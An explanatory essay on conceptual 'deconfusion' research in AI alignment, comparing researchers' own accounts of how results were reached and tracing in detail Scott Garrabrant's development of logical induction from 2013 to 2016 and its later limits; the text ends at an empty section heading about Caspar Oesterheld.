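# How alignment researchers say their conceptual results were reached, and which working habits paid off

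## What deconfusion is and how to tell whether a technique paid off

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their makers and users intend. They focus particularly on systems that may come to outperform the people supervising them, because those people could no longer catch every mistake by checking the work.

Many alignment researchers run experiments on existing models, while others work on concepts the field relies on, such as "goal", "agent" and "optimization", which people often use but struggle to define. Nate Soares coined the word "deconfusion" for this conceptual work while he led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, where much of it began. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) describes deconfusion as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

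Soares's first example is infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused about it. By twenty, he was no longer confused. He was not as good a mathematician as Georg Cantor, who founded the theory of infinite sets in the nineteenth century, but he had learned the concepts that Cantor and others worked out.

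The repair is to say that two collections have the same size when we can pair off their members with none left over. If we add eight new objects to the counting numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can pair the new objects with the numbers 1 to 8 and each old number n with n + 8. The enlarged collection therefore has the same size as the original, and in that sense 8 plus infinity is infinity. Under this definition, subtraction goes wrong because removing collections of the same size can leave different amounts. Removing all the counting numbers from the counting numbers leaves nothing, removing only those above 8 leaves eight, and removing the even ones leaves infinitely many. "Infinity minus infinity" therefore has no single value, so we can't subtract infinity from both sides of an equation.

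Soares takes further examples from the history of science. Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electromagnetic effects by following intuitions that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday and invented a formal language that, according to Soares, reduced those pages to three lines. Archimedes did useful work in what is now integral and differential calculus some two thousand years before calculus existed in a teachable form. Soares argues that both fields began to grow quickly only after somebody had formalized the intuitions, because many researchers could then share them accurately. His account simplifies the history a little. Maxwell's 1865 paper has twenty equations, and about twenty years later Oliver Heaviside reduced them to the handful that students now learn.

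Soares recalls that conversations about AI's dangers in 1998 tended to go in circles. Serious people said that intelligence was an incoherent concept, or that anyone could just unplug the machine. By 2018 a fourteen-year-old could skip that stage by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Plenty of confusion remained, including some of Soares's own. Some dangers seem to arise only once a system reasons about the real world. The chess computer Deep Blue reasoned only about a board, whereas a hunter-gatherer who believes that spirits fill the forest reasons about the real world despite being wrong about most of the physics. Accuracy therefore can't be the difference. Soares could suggest only that the hunter-gatherer's mind holds little representations of reality, and he suspected that this phrase was confused as well.

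### What the word should cover

The same trouble turns up in ordinary life when two colleagues who live in the same building disagree about whether the bus or the bicycle is the faster way to work. The bus takes 15 minutes after an average wait of 10, and the bicycle takes 20. Both colleagues have these numbers right, but they can keep arguing because one means time in motion and the other means time from door to desk. Once they agree on door to desk, the bicycle is faster by five minutes. They could choose between the two meanings because they needed the answer to decide when to leave home. An engineer comparing vehicles would have chosen time in motion.

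This link between a definition and its use is also central to alignment researcher Adam Shimi's account of deconfusion. In his doctoral thesis on the theory of distributed computing (how separate machines coordinate), Shimi took an existing formalism, worked out exactly how it related to the models most researchers used, and showed what the abstraction lost. The thesis contained hardly any new algorithms or impossibility results. His advisers were interested, but neither they nor his reviewers quite knew what to do with it. He later concluded that he had been doing deconfusion all along and that his colleagues used the word too narrowly. He wrote this in a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of this research appears, and the site's *Deconfusion* page dates the post to 13 June 2021. Some colleagues used the word only for MIRI's fundamental research on agency, while others used it to mean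 distillation, the writing of clearer explanations of known results.

Shimi defines deconfusion as reducing a confusing idea to ideas that are better understood, with an application in mind. The work may produce what he calls a handle, which is a definition or formula precise enough to criticize. If the definitions keep lacking the same basic parts, the researcher has to build those parts first, and Shimi calls the result a language. Sometimes the researcher instead finds that another field has already done the work and translates the problem into its terms. Shimi doesn't count someone as confused if they just haven't studied a good textbook they already have. On that view, Cantor did the deconfusing and the young Soares only learned the result. Soares, however, considers passing on such understanding a large part of what makes the work worth doing.

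One reader objected to the demand for an application. The reader argued that deconfusion makes a fuzzy, intuitive idea concrete and well specified, and that people usually start because they notice everyone using some word in conflicting ways, so no application needs to be involved. The reader added that a completely deconfused concept will, almost by definition, have a natural formalization (a mathematical definition one can prove theorems about), and that writing it down tests understanding, much as writing a program does even if nobody runs it. Shimi agreed with nearly all of this, but thought that for some purposes researchers can stop well short of full formality and still have what they need.

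The two positions are closer than they look, because Shimi counts curiosity as an application, so his condition excludes almost nothing. It does provide a stopping rule. The two colleagues could stop once they agreed on one meaning of "faster", since they had no use for a general theory of speed. Soares's description is loose enough to fit either view, and LessWrong's page, last edited in May 2026, records both a narrow use of "deconfusion" for a branch of alignment research and a broad one for any subject.

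### Three senses of "paid off"

A piece of deconfusion can pay off in three ways. It may clear up the question the researcher started with, other researchers may build on it, or it may change how people train, test or deploy AI systems. Work pays off in some of these ways but not others often enough that each needs to be judged separately.

Soares's historical examples show that an intuition can help the person who has it long before others can build on it. Faraday's intuitions served him very well, but physicists could build little on them until Maxwell found the language for them. The delay was much longer for Archimedes's intuitions.

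The theorems on power-seeking by Alex Turner, then a doctoral student, are a recent case. Turner had set out to explain instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals favour the same intermediate steps, such as staying operational. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Turner (2022) writes that this was a mystery to him in 2019 and no longer is, but that he should have stopped working on the subject much sooner. When a commenter asked why, he imagined a future historian writing that alignment might never have been solved without his work on power-seeking. He thought this sounded unlikely, though he conceded that one can belittle almost any research this way. The commenter found it plausible, since other people might use the formalism to design systems without incentives to seek power. The commenter had also been giving the paper to reinforcement-learning researchers at DeepMind,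 for whom a formal conference paper was a much better reference than the older informal essay on the topic. So by 2022 Turner had answered his question and the theorems had some use in persuading others, but any effect on working systems was still a hope.

A technique can pay off in one sense and not another because each sense has different requirements. To clear up a question, a definition has to give sensible answers in the cases the researcher cares about, which may all be toy models small enough to work through on paper. Other researchers can build on it only if they learn it, accept its assumptions and have problems it fits. For it to change real systems, its idealizations must also hold, at least roughly, for the systems people build. Logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted, greatly excited its discoverers. Anna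 Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quotes, said it involved no practical engineering at all. She meant this as a kind of praise, and said that without the idea of deconfusion, most of what MIRI did would have looked inane to her.

Engineers can also build a working system while still confused about the underlying concepts. Soares worried about this in 2018. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding of it, and he saw no reason why AI developers would need a coherent concept of optimization to build a very capable optimizer.

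A researcher knows fairly soon whether a question has stopped bothering him, but others can take decades to use the result, so a verdict of "no use" after five years may be premature. The same delay lets the author of a useless result keep claiming that it needs more time. Soares acknowledged that, for the time being, people had to recognize MIRI's progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding let anyone do.

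### The accounts

A few alignment researchers have publicly described how they reached a conceptual result, or failed to. Scott Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* traces the discovery almost month by month. Nguyen (2024), *How to do conceptual research*, reports the account of Caspar Oesterheld, who works on how AI systems might bargain and cooperate. Turner followed the essay on his doctorate with a 2024 retrospective on shard theory, the proposal that trained systems hold many small, situation-dependent influences on their decisions instead of one fixed goal. John Wentworth reports regularly on his search for natural abstractions, concepts that very different minds would all arrive at, most recently in his 2025 update to *The Plan*. Thomas Kwa spent a year on a deconfusion project that Soares mentored, and discussed it with two interviewers in Bird Concept, Kwa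 and Raemon (2023), *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*.

| Account | Written | Period described | Outcome, in the researcher's own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant on logical induction | After September 2016 | June 2013 to 2016 | One criterion met two goals he had pursued separately |
| Nguyen's interview with Oesterheld | May 2024 | From 2009 or 2010 on | Three ideas, each later worked out in a paper or report |
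| Turner on his doctorate | 2022 | 2018 to 2022 | Power-seeking no longer a mystery; should have stopped sooner |
| Turner on shard theory | October 2024 | February to December 2022 | Broadly correct, with its most interesting parts unexplored |
| Kwa on a year at MIRI | September 2023 | September 2022 to September 2023 | Underwhelming output; learned to think more concretely |
| Wentworth on natural abstractions | 2025 update | 2023 to 2025 | Still in progress |

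### How far recollection is evidence of method

Only one account in the table, Kwa's, describes a project that ended without a result, so the table is a poor sample. People whose research came to nothing have little reason to write its history. Suppose that 100 researchers work on hard questions, that 80 of them take long walks to think, and that one in twenty succeeds whether or not they walk. Four walkers and one non-walker will then have a success to describe. Anyone who collects those five accounts will find walking in four of them and may well recommend it, although it made no difference. They would need accounts from the other 95 researchers to see that walkers and non-walkers succeeded at the same rate.

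Secrecy makes the record even less complete. In 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep the technical details of its new research private, and said that nobody in the group expected the work to fail soon. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, have since come to regard their past research efforts as failures, but because the details stayed private, outsiders could not work out which habits had served them badly. The policy also affected Kwa's team, which needed Soares's approval to share his ideas outside the project. Because the project aimed to absorb his way of thinking, the team could seldom tell which of its own ideas it was free to share. Kwa says this discouraged them from sharing anything.

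Authors are also grading their own work. When Soares lists MIRI's successes at deconfusion, he adds "according to me, at least", and the caveat applies to every row of the table. The bias can also be unfavorable. Kwa told his interviewers that he felt annoyed or angry, hoped he was not misrepresenting anything for emotional reasons, and offered to correct the text if he was. Eleven days later he added that he stood by it. Outsiders can check whether other people built on a result or whether it changed a training method. They mostly have to rely on the author to say whether it cleared up the author's own question, although they can always try the new definition on a case the author never considered.

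Even an honest author with nothing at stake may not know how a discovery happened. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar gathered some of the best evidence for this by recording scientists while they worked. He observed them for a year at Stanford University in the early 1990s, according to The Transmitter's *In memoriam Kevin Dunbar, who traced the neural basis of human reasoning*. In *How scientists think*, Dunbar (1997) explains that all six leading molecular biologists he approached agreed to take part, and that he chose four of their laboratories. He spent four months getting to know the people and their work. He found that the weekly laboratory meeting gave a fuller picture of how ideas developed than interviews, notebooks or papers did, so he recorded the meetings and interviewed the presenting scientist before and after each one. By the end of the year he had followed 19 research projects.

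In 16 of those meetings, four from each laboratory, Dunbar's coders counted 99 analogies. Forty compared two things within the same organism, and 57 drew on a different organism. Only two came from outside biology, and the scientists used both to explain something, not to form a hypothesis. This contrasts with famous stories of discovery by distant analogy, such as Kekulé's snake and the benzene ring or Rutherford's solar system and the atom. Dunbar cites historians who doubt that either image played any part in the discovery. When he interviewed the scientists after the meetings, they rarely remembered the everyday analogies they had made.

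Dunbar recorded one discovery as it happened. A postdoctoral researcher reported that two types of immune cell, each of which he had expected to find in only one part of the body, had turned up in both the heart and the joints. (Dunbar disguised the diseases to protect the laboratory.) Everyone in the group had assumed that a single mechanism brought the cells into an organ and started the disease there. By the end of their discussion, they had proposed two mechanisms, one for entry and one for the disease. Splitting one muddled concept into two is close to what alignment researchers mean by deconfusion. One week, one month, three months and nine months later, Dunbar asked the postdoc how the discovery had come about. The postdoc never mentioned the analogies, or that the group had done the reasoning together.

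That is one man's memory of one meeting in an experimental science, so the result may not fully apply to mathematicians. But it suggests that accounts of research are likely to omit what the postdoc forgot, which was the small intermediate steps and other people's contributions. Dunbar thinks scientists then tend to mistake the last step for the cause. Garrabrant recalls noticing the key idea of logical induction while walking to work in February 2016. He may well have done so, but the walk followed more than two years of failed and partly successful attempts, much of it with other people. To his credit, he names the colleagues who supplied particular pieces and says where he can't remember which ideas he already had at a given date.

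Dated documents help with this. Blog posts were a large part of how Garrabrant kept himself motivated from May 2015, and they left a record of his work. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Garrabrant (2015) describes a failed attempt at a problem he called the Benford test, in which an algorithm must give sensible odds on statements that look random to any quick method. He published it on 22 June 2015 because he found the failure surprising and instructive. His later history covers months of failure on that problem in a single clause, so a reader who wants to see the dead ends has to go back to posts like this one. Readers can also correct a history, as when one pointed out that the linchpin discovery probably belonged in February 2016 and Garrabrant fixed the date.

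Institutions and co-workers provide another check on a researcher's recollection. Oesterheld remembers coming up with surrogate goals, a way of changing what an AI system values so that threats against it do less harm, during a conversation with his colleague Tobias Baumann. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), where Oesterheld worked, keeps a public list of research on the idea, *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. It dates his unpublished proposal to 2016, eight years before the interview, and credits Baumann with naming the idea and publishing the first post on it, both in 2017. Nobody can now confirm what the two men said to each other, but the dates and Baumann's early involvement fit Oesterheld's account.

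Soares replied to Kwa in the published dialogue with his own account, including his side of a misunderstanding over which research he had encouraged. In a comment on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, one reader agreed that it is hard to know what to do with an opaque and possibly intractable problem, but rejected many of Kwa's general claims and defended investment in early-stage deconfusion. The reader was disputing the lessons Kwa drew, so the evidence about what happened comes from Kwa's and Soares's memories.

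## Logical induction, 2013 to 2016

In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within a fixed distance of each other. The twin prime conjecture is the stronger claim that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) recall being tempted to trust the conjecture more after Zhang's proof, and ask how much more they should have trusted it.

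Ordinary probability theory doesn't cover uncertainty about unproven mathematical claims, because it assumes that a reasoner has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows. Take the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same laws give it a probability of 0. Most people who haven't looked the digit up would say 10%, which the theory doesn't allow.

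Researchers use the term "logical uncertainty" for uncertainty about an answer that already follows from the axioms but that the reasoner hasn't worked out. Enough thinking will resolve it, unlike uncertainty about a coin tossed in another room. Bayes' theorem gives a rule for updating beliefs after seeing the coin, but nobody had an equally good rule for updating them halfway through a calculation. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed this gap by 1950.

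Researchers also had not agreed on what a solution would look like. They mostly wrote down properties a good reasoner should have, and Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen of these, some of which contradict each other. Much of the work between 2013 and 2016 therefore went into deciding what a solution should achieve.

### A first proposal and a test it inspired

Scott Garrabrant trained in combinatorics at the University of California, Los Angeles. His *History of the Development of Logical Induction* begins with his first LessWrong post, in June 2013, about merging several different probabilities for the same event. He wanted an agent that could hold separate probabilities for two claims and reconcile them on learning that the claims were logically equivalent. From this he developed a way of assigning probabilities to all the sentences of a mathematical theory. The procedure finds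 a set of sentences whose probabilities should add up to one but don't, and shifts them until they do. For example, if a claim and its negation both had probability 0.6, it might lower each to 0.5. Each change can upset other sums, so the procedure repeats. Garrabrant conjectured that the probabilities would eventually settle.

In December 2013 Garrabrant described the idea to Abram Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person at his local LessWrong meetup. Demski thought it was either wrong or equivalent to a proposal of his own. Garrabrant says Demski was right and had the better version. Demski was also almost the only other person attempting the same thing, which Garrabrant calls very lucky. The only working habit that might explain it is a willingness to talk about unfinished work with whoever was around.

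The two men tried to prove the conjecture, and in April 2014 they started a local workshop on the subject under MIRIx, a MIRI program for such groups. They gave up the method after finding that observing one logical fact could drastically lower the probability it gave to another claim. They still presented it at MIRI in August, where they met Soares, Yudkowsky and the researchers Benya Fallenstein and Paul Christiano. At some point the group discussed what probability to give to a very late digit being 0.

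Soon afterwards Garrabrant set his Los Angeles group a new project, the Benford test. In the test, an algorithm works through a long list of mathematical sentences. On day n, it has a limited time to produce a probability for the nth sentence. Sentences of the form "the nth Ackermann number starts with a 1" are scattered through the list. The first Ackermann number is 1, the second is 4, and the third is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below it.

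Nobody can write such a number out to look at its first digit. When n is a power of 10, however, the nth Ackermann number is also a power of 10, so it starts with a 1. For other values of n, Garrabrant assumes that no quick method can do better than using the overall frequency as the probability, and he takes that frequency from Benford's law. A number starts with a 1 when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is less than log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. If those fractional parts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 30.1% of the numbers start with a 1. An algorithm passes the test if its probabilities approach 1 on the powers of 10 and 0.301 on the rest.

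Anyone could pass the test by writing 0.301 into the program, so Garrabrant asked for an algorithm that passes "in a natural way", which is an informal condition. The test also assumes that the first digits look random. Garrabrant told readers who doubted this to substitute any other sequence they believed to be unpredictable.

The test was still concrete enough for proposals to fail it, and everything the group tried for about six months failed. Garrabrant also defined a weak version, in which the algorithm is told beforehand that only the Ackermann sentences will count. He announced that a strategy resembling Solomonoff induction, which weighs all possible programs by their simplicity and fit to the data, could pass the weak version. In June 2015, in the post on a surprising failure mentioned earlier, he reported that an attempt of this kind didn't pass the full test. Without a test that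 separated the two cases, it would have been easy to count the strategy as a success.

The test also ruled out a popular way of avoiding the problem. In MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of the group's results, Garrabrant describes a common approach that assumes the reasoner already knows every consequence of its axioms and assigns probabilities only to sentences the axioms leave undecided. The axioms do decide the first digit of an Ackermann number, since in principle one can compute it, so this approach doesn't help with the Benford sentences.

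### Two methods with opposite faults

In March 2015 Garrabrant found an algorithm that passed. He calls it "really hacky and ugly", and he knew that writing it up would be a chore. He asked Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, for a summer job to turn it into a paper, but became a contractor instead. His first MIRI workshop, that May, included time for writing posts on the institute's research forum, which got him into the habit of blogging regularly. He published the algorithm, named BenfordLearner, on the forum on 24 August 2015, with a proof that it also found the right frequency in a wider class of irregular sequences.

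While writing the paper, he noticed a serious fault. The algorithm did well on long runs of similar sentences, but he couldn't tell whether its probability for any single sentence, such as a claim about one digit, would ever converge.

Demski's method had the opposite character. Its probabilities converged, and they were coherent in the limit. This meant that every theorem would end up at 1, every contradiction at 0, and no claim would end up less probable than a claim that implied it. The philosopher and logician Haim Gaifman had formalized this property in 1964, and Garrabrant calls it limit coherence. But limit coherence doesn't constrain the probabilities at any finite time. Suppose that a program will output a single number. A method can put 100% on both the claim that the number is 0 and the claim that it is 1 until the program finishes, then correct itself, and still be coherent in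 the limit.

Garrabrant adjusted his framework to fit both methods, and set out to find one algorithm that did both jobs. Part of his reason was aesthetic. He hoped that nothing as hacky as the March algorithm could do both, so he would have to find a better idea.

In July 2015, at a MIRI summer program, he defined inductive coherence, a stronger form of limit coherence that he expected to produce sensible behavior sooner. For example, when two claims exclude each other, a method must detect this and keep their probabilities from adding up to more than 1, even while both are unresolved. He had no algorithm that achieved inductive coherence, but a couple of months later Fallenstein showed that a modified version of Demski's method did.

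Meanwhile he worked on the Benford side. By November he had a much cleaner algorithm built on "sleeping experts", a machine learning technique that combines many hypotheses and lets each one make predictions on only some days. In December, by then a full-time MIRI employee, he wrote a stronger version of the Benford test, which his algorithm failed. He chose this version because he thought it would push the algorithm towards limit coherence. He passed the new test in January 2016 using a lemma that his colleague Jessica Taylor had proved for another purpose.

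### The gambler who can't get rich

In February 2016, Garrabrant realized that the Benford test and limit coherence were both special cases of a single condition. The condition treats the probability of a claim as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. It requires that no gambler who starts with finite wealth, sees each day's prices and chooses when to bet can make unlimited money.

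A gambler can profit from an algorithm that fails the Benford test. Suppose the algorithm keeps pricing the Ackermann claims at $0.50 each, leaving aside the powers of 10, when about 30.1% of them are true. The gambler sells a ticket on each claim that pays $1 if the claim is true. Over a thousand claims, he takes in $500, pays out about $301 and keeps about $199, and there are always more claims to bet on. Until the claims are settled, he can't rule out that they are all true, so he should keep only a few bets open at a time and stake only a fraction of his wealth on them.

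Another gambler profits from incoherent prices. If a claim and its negation each cost $0.40, he buys both for $0.80. Exactly one is true, so the pair returns $1, and he gains $0.20 without knowing anything about the subject. If each costs $0.60, he sells both for $1.20 and pays out $1. Prices that never settle are just as easy to exploit. If a ticket swings between $0.30 and $0.60 forever, he buys low, sells high and gains $0.30 each cycle.

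This way of judging beliefs goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1931 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937, who defended the ordinary laws of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Their standard is too strict for mathematical claims, since a bookmaker can win simply by knowing a theorem that the other party hasn't proved. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 had called for a weaker one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had argued in 2013 that questions like this need the theory of computational complexity, which studies how much time and memory problems take to solve. Garrabrant's group combined these ideas by limiting how much computation the bookmaker may do.

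*History of the Development of Logical Induction* leaves all of this out, and one reader complained that the market seemed to come from nowhere. The reader asked how important Dutch-book theorems had been in suggesting it. A commenter predicted that the answer would be "somewhere between 'very' and 'crucially' important". *Logical Induction* supports that guess, as it calls Dutch-book arguments a key inspiration.

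### The criterion

The formal statement needs four definitions.

- A market is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Each list gives every sentence of the language a rational price from 0 to 1.
- A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, each containing the one before. We can think of Dₙ as everything that mathematicians have proved by day n.
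- A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n determines how many tickets to buy or sell at that day's prices, as a continuous function of all prices up to and including that day. The trader is efficiently computable if some program can write out the nth strategy in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.
- A trader exploits the market if its possible net worth, taken over all days, has a floor but no ceiling. The possible values on day n come from adding up its cash and tickets in every assignment of "true" and "false" that makes all of Dₙ true and respects the words "and", "or" and "not".

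A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A market that meets this criterion is called a logical inductor.

The floor in the last definition excludes gamblers who get rich only by risking unlimited debt. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) call this limit "finite risk tolerance" in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. The definition also sets no ceiling on a trader's gains, so a market can lose any finite sum and still meet the criterion. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about prices on any particular day, and they can be nonsense for the first million days provided that traders can't go on profiting from them.

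### Why such prices exist

It isn't obvious that any market can meet this standard, because traders see the prices before they bet, but the prices must be set to account for those bets. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader who buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 cents or above makes money from the market at every price. At 49 cents, for example, the sentence is true and the trader gains 51 cents on each ticket bought, while at 50 cents it is false and the trader gains 50 cents on each ticket sold.

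The definition requires strategies to be continuous because sudden switches cause the trouble. For example, a trader can buy ten tickets at any price up to 0.49, sell ten at any price from 0.51, and shift evenly from buying to selling in between. At 0.50 this trader makes no trade, so it gains nothing. The requirement limits traders very little, because the range over which they shift can be as narrow as one likes. In effect, traders read the prices to a finite number of decimal places.

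With many sentences, a change in one price can alter the bets on all the others, so the prices have to be set together. Consider a rule that takes any list of prices and raises each one a little if the trader wants to buy that sentence, or lowers it if the trader wants to sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. The rule is continuous because the trader's demand is, and it maps the closed box of possible price lists into itself, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one list unchanged. At those prices, the trader either leaves a sentence alone, buys it at 1 or sells it at 0. None of these can make money, since a ticket never pays more than 1 or less than 0.

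A program may not be able to find those prices exactly, but it can search through rational prices until it finds some that limit the trader's gain on day n to at most $1/2ⁿ. The trader's total gain over all days is then at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 dollar.

The construction handles all the efficiently computable traders at once by merging them into a single "supertrader". It adds more of them from a list each day, caps what each one can lose, and gives smaller stakes to those further down the list, which limits the supertrader's total loss. If any trader on the list could make unlimited money, its gains, even at a small stake, would eventually outweigh the capped losses of the rest, and the supertrader would make unlimited money too. But the construction sets the market's prices so that the supertrader never gains more than $1. Therefore no trader on the list can exploit the market.

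Taylor was the first to see that continuity would help. She and others had already used it for reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. On the day of Garrabrant's insight, he and Taylor proved that a market can prevent any continuous gambler from exploiting it, and that continuous gamblers are enough to enforce both the Benford test and limit coherence. About ten years earlier, Vladimir Vovk and others had used a similar argument in statistics to develop "defensive forecasting", a method of choosing forecasts that leave a continuous betting strategy with nothing to gain.

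With hindsight, the sleeping experts of November look like an early form of the gamblers of February, because an expert could stay silent just as a gambler can decline to bet. Garrabrant had noticed in November that an expert who could see the overall forecast could avoid being judged on a given day by repeating the average, much as a gambler who accepts the market price has no reason to trade. He says himself that the November algorithm was close to logical induction, so the step he took on the walk to work was smaller than it sounds. He had already made most of the progress by keeping an ugly algorithm and cleaning it up.

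The group spent another six months tidying the theory but never had to improve the algorithm. Garrabrant says the first version already had basically all the properties in the final paper. He and his colleagues had aimed for two of their seventeen desirable properties, that a program can compute the probabilities and that no one can exploit them in practice. Ten more followed as theorems. For example, a logical inductor's probabilities come to match actual frequencies, and it expects its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones. These theorems are the best evidence that the criterion captures something real about reasoning, because a condition made up to satisfy two properties would be unlikely to imply ten others.

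### Checking the story

Garrabrant wrote his history after the success, but others left records closer to the time. The most useful is Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, written that September. The foundation Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI and had asked twelve reviewers to assess some of MIRI's recent papers, including one on inductive coherence and one that continued the Benford line of work, on learning from results that arrive after long delays.

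Soares's account matches Garrabrant's. He writes that the method in one paper respected logical relationships between claims, that the method in the other learned from observed patterns, and that the simple ways of achieving each had looked incompatible. Attempts to combine them led to logical induction. Soares worked in the same office as Garrabrant, so his account is not fully independent support. The two papers came out in April 2016, two months after the discovery that made them largely obsolete, so the publication dates give the wrong order of the steps. At that time, the group hadn't decided whether to publish logical induction at all.

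The reviewers weren't impressed by the intermediate results. One was "not extremely impressed" with inductive coherence, and another thought the paper on delays added very little to what was known. A third found gaps in that paper's proofs, which Taylor then filled in a published clarification. Soares largely agreed about the papers' merits, saying that neither was particularly compelling on its own. He had told the foundation beforehand that he gave the paper on delays an 8% chance of being rated "good" by an outside reviewer, and the one on inductive coherence a 20% chance. He expected the interest to come from having the two side by side.

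A researcher who needed each step to impress outsiders would probably have dropped this project in 2015. The reviews also show a drawback of carrying on, which is that outsiders, including the foundation's advisers, had no way of telling that two unimpressive papers would soon lead to something important. The habit of accepting an inelegant solution as a step worked for Garrabrant partly because he had a definite next goal.

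More people contributed than a story about a walk to work would suggest. The September 2015 announcement of the Benford result names five co-authors, including Demski. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) presented the result at a conference the following July, with a seventh author added. Fallenstein supplied the algorithm for inductive coherence, and Taylor supplied a lemma and the use of continuity. Garrabrant can't tell us how the project would have gone if Demski had been at a different meetup.

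### What came of it

Garrabrant had answered the question he set himself in 2015, and his answer changed at least one influential outsider's opinion. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), the foundation had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. A year later it recommended $3.75 million over three years, mainly because a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding had reviewed logical induction very positively. Most of the foundation's technical advisers still gave it reason to doubt the value of MIRI's research, and the review persuaded it only that the work had a real chance of proving extremely valuable.

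Garrabrant and colleagues say in the paper that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and is "ultimately impractical". Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that might take are poor. It also can't direct its effort towards the questions that matter for a particular decision. No algorithm of this kind could satisfy one of the seventeen properties. Gaifman had asked that a reasoner become certain of a general law as it sees every instance confirmed, and no computable method can do that while also being coherent in the limit.

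The most serious problem arose when researchers tried to use logical inductors to make decisions, which was one of MIRI's main reasons for wanting them. Garrabrant described it in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), seven months after the original paper appeared. Suppose that an agent can take $5 or $10. It uses a logical inductor to estimate the utility of each choice and takes the one with the higher estimate, so it should take the $10. But suppose that one trader holds most of the money in the market and bets that taking the $10 would bring nothing, using contracts that are void unless the agent takes it. This bet lowers the estimate for the $10, so the agent takes the $5. A betting market corrects mistakes by making traders lose money on them, but this trader's contracts are now void, so it loses nothing and can repeat the bet the next day.

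An obvious fix is to have the agent occasionally choose at random, so that false bets lose money. This works in the simple case, as long as no random choice is disastrous. It fails when the payoff depends on what others predict the agent will do. Garrabrant gives an example in which the agent earns the amount it takes plus 100 times the market's probability that it would take the 5. An agent that nearly always takes the 5 earns about 105, while one that nearly always takes the 10 earns little more than 10. The agent still learns to take the 10, because the market can't predict the random choices. Its probability is therefore the same either way, and on those occasions taking the 10 always earns 5 more.

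His other obstacle is that an agent can learn information it would have done better to ignore. For example, an agent might see the result of a coin toss that no one else sees, then choose between taking 5 and taking 10. On heads, it also receives 100 if a powerful predictor expects that it would have taken the 5 on tails. An agent that takes the 10 on heads and the 5 on tails averages (110 + 5)/2, or 57.5, while an agent that always takes the 10 averages 10. Once the agent has seen tails, however, it has nothing to gain by taking the 5. A Bayesian agent can avoid this problem by using its beliefs from before the toss to choose a policy for both outcomes. A logical inductor's beliefs about mathematics keep changing as it computes, and it has no fixed starting point to go back to.

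One commenter pointed out that agents able to consult an ideal source of proofs don't need random exploration, and suggested that the first obstacle might come from the approximation rather than the ideal. Someone replied that this was true for the choice between $5 and $10, but that the aim was to handle cases in which the agent can't prove what its actions will lead to and has to learn from experience. Garrabrant thought both obstacles were general enough to arise outside logical induction. Caspar Oesterheld later extended the idea in decision auctions, which apply the betting approach directly to choices.

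Garrabrant's own view of logical induction had changed by June 2021, when Daniel Filan interviewed him about his next large result, finite factored sets. These describe a finite collection of possibilities as all the combinations of answers to a few independent questions, and use this structure to work out which facts come earlier in time. In the interview, *9 - Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (Filan, 2021), he described several of the same habits as before. He still thought by writing. He still kept ideas that were wrong in many ways as long as they produced good new ones, and if a correction stopped an idea from being fruitful, he would undo it. He again relied on an outside check, this time for novelty rather than success. He counted the ways to factor a set of each size and was shocked to find the resulting sequence missing from an online encyclopedia of some 300,000 integer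 sequences. Unlike before, he had spent most of the previous year thinking alone. He believed this had done him good, because he had sometimes made the mistake of averaging his opinions with those of the people around him. This time he was motivated by dissatisfaction with his own previous framework, which assumed structure he wanted to derive. He had come to feel the same way about logical induction. He said Demski took it more seriously than anybody and was building on it, but he himself thought it rested on a notion of time that he didn't yet understand, and he wanted to go back and start from there.

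## Caspar Oesterheld's three results on bargaining, cooperation and decisions

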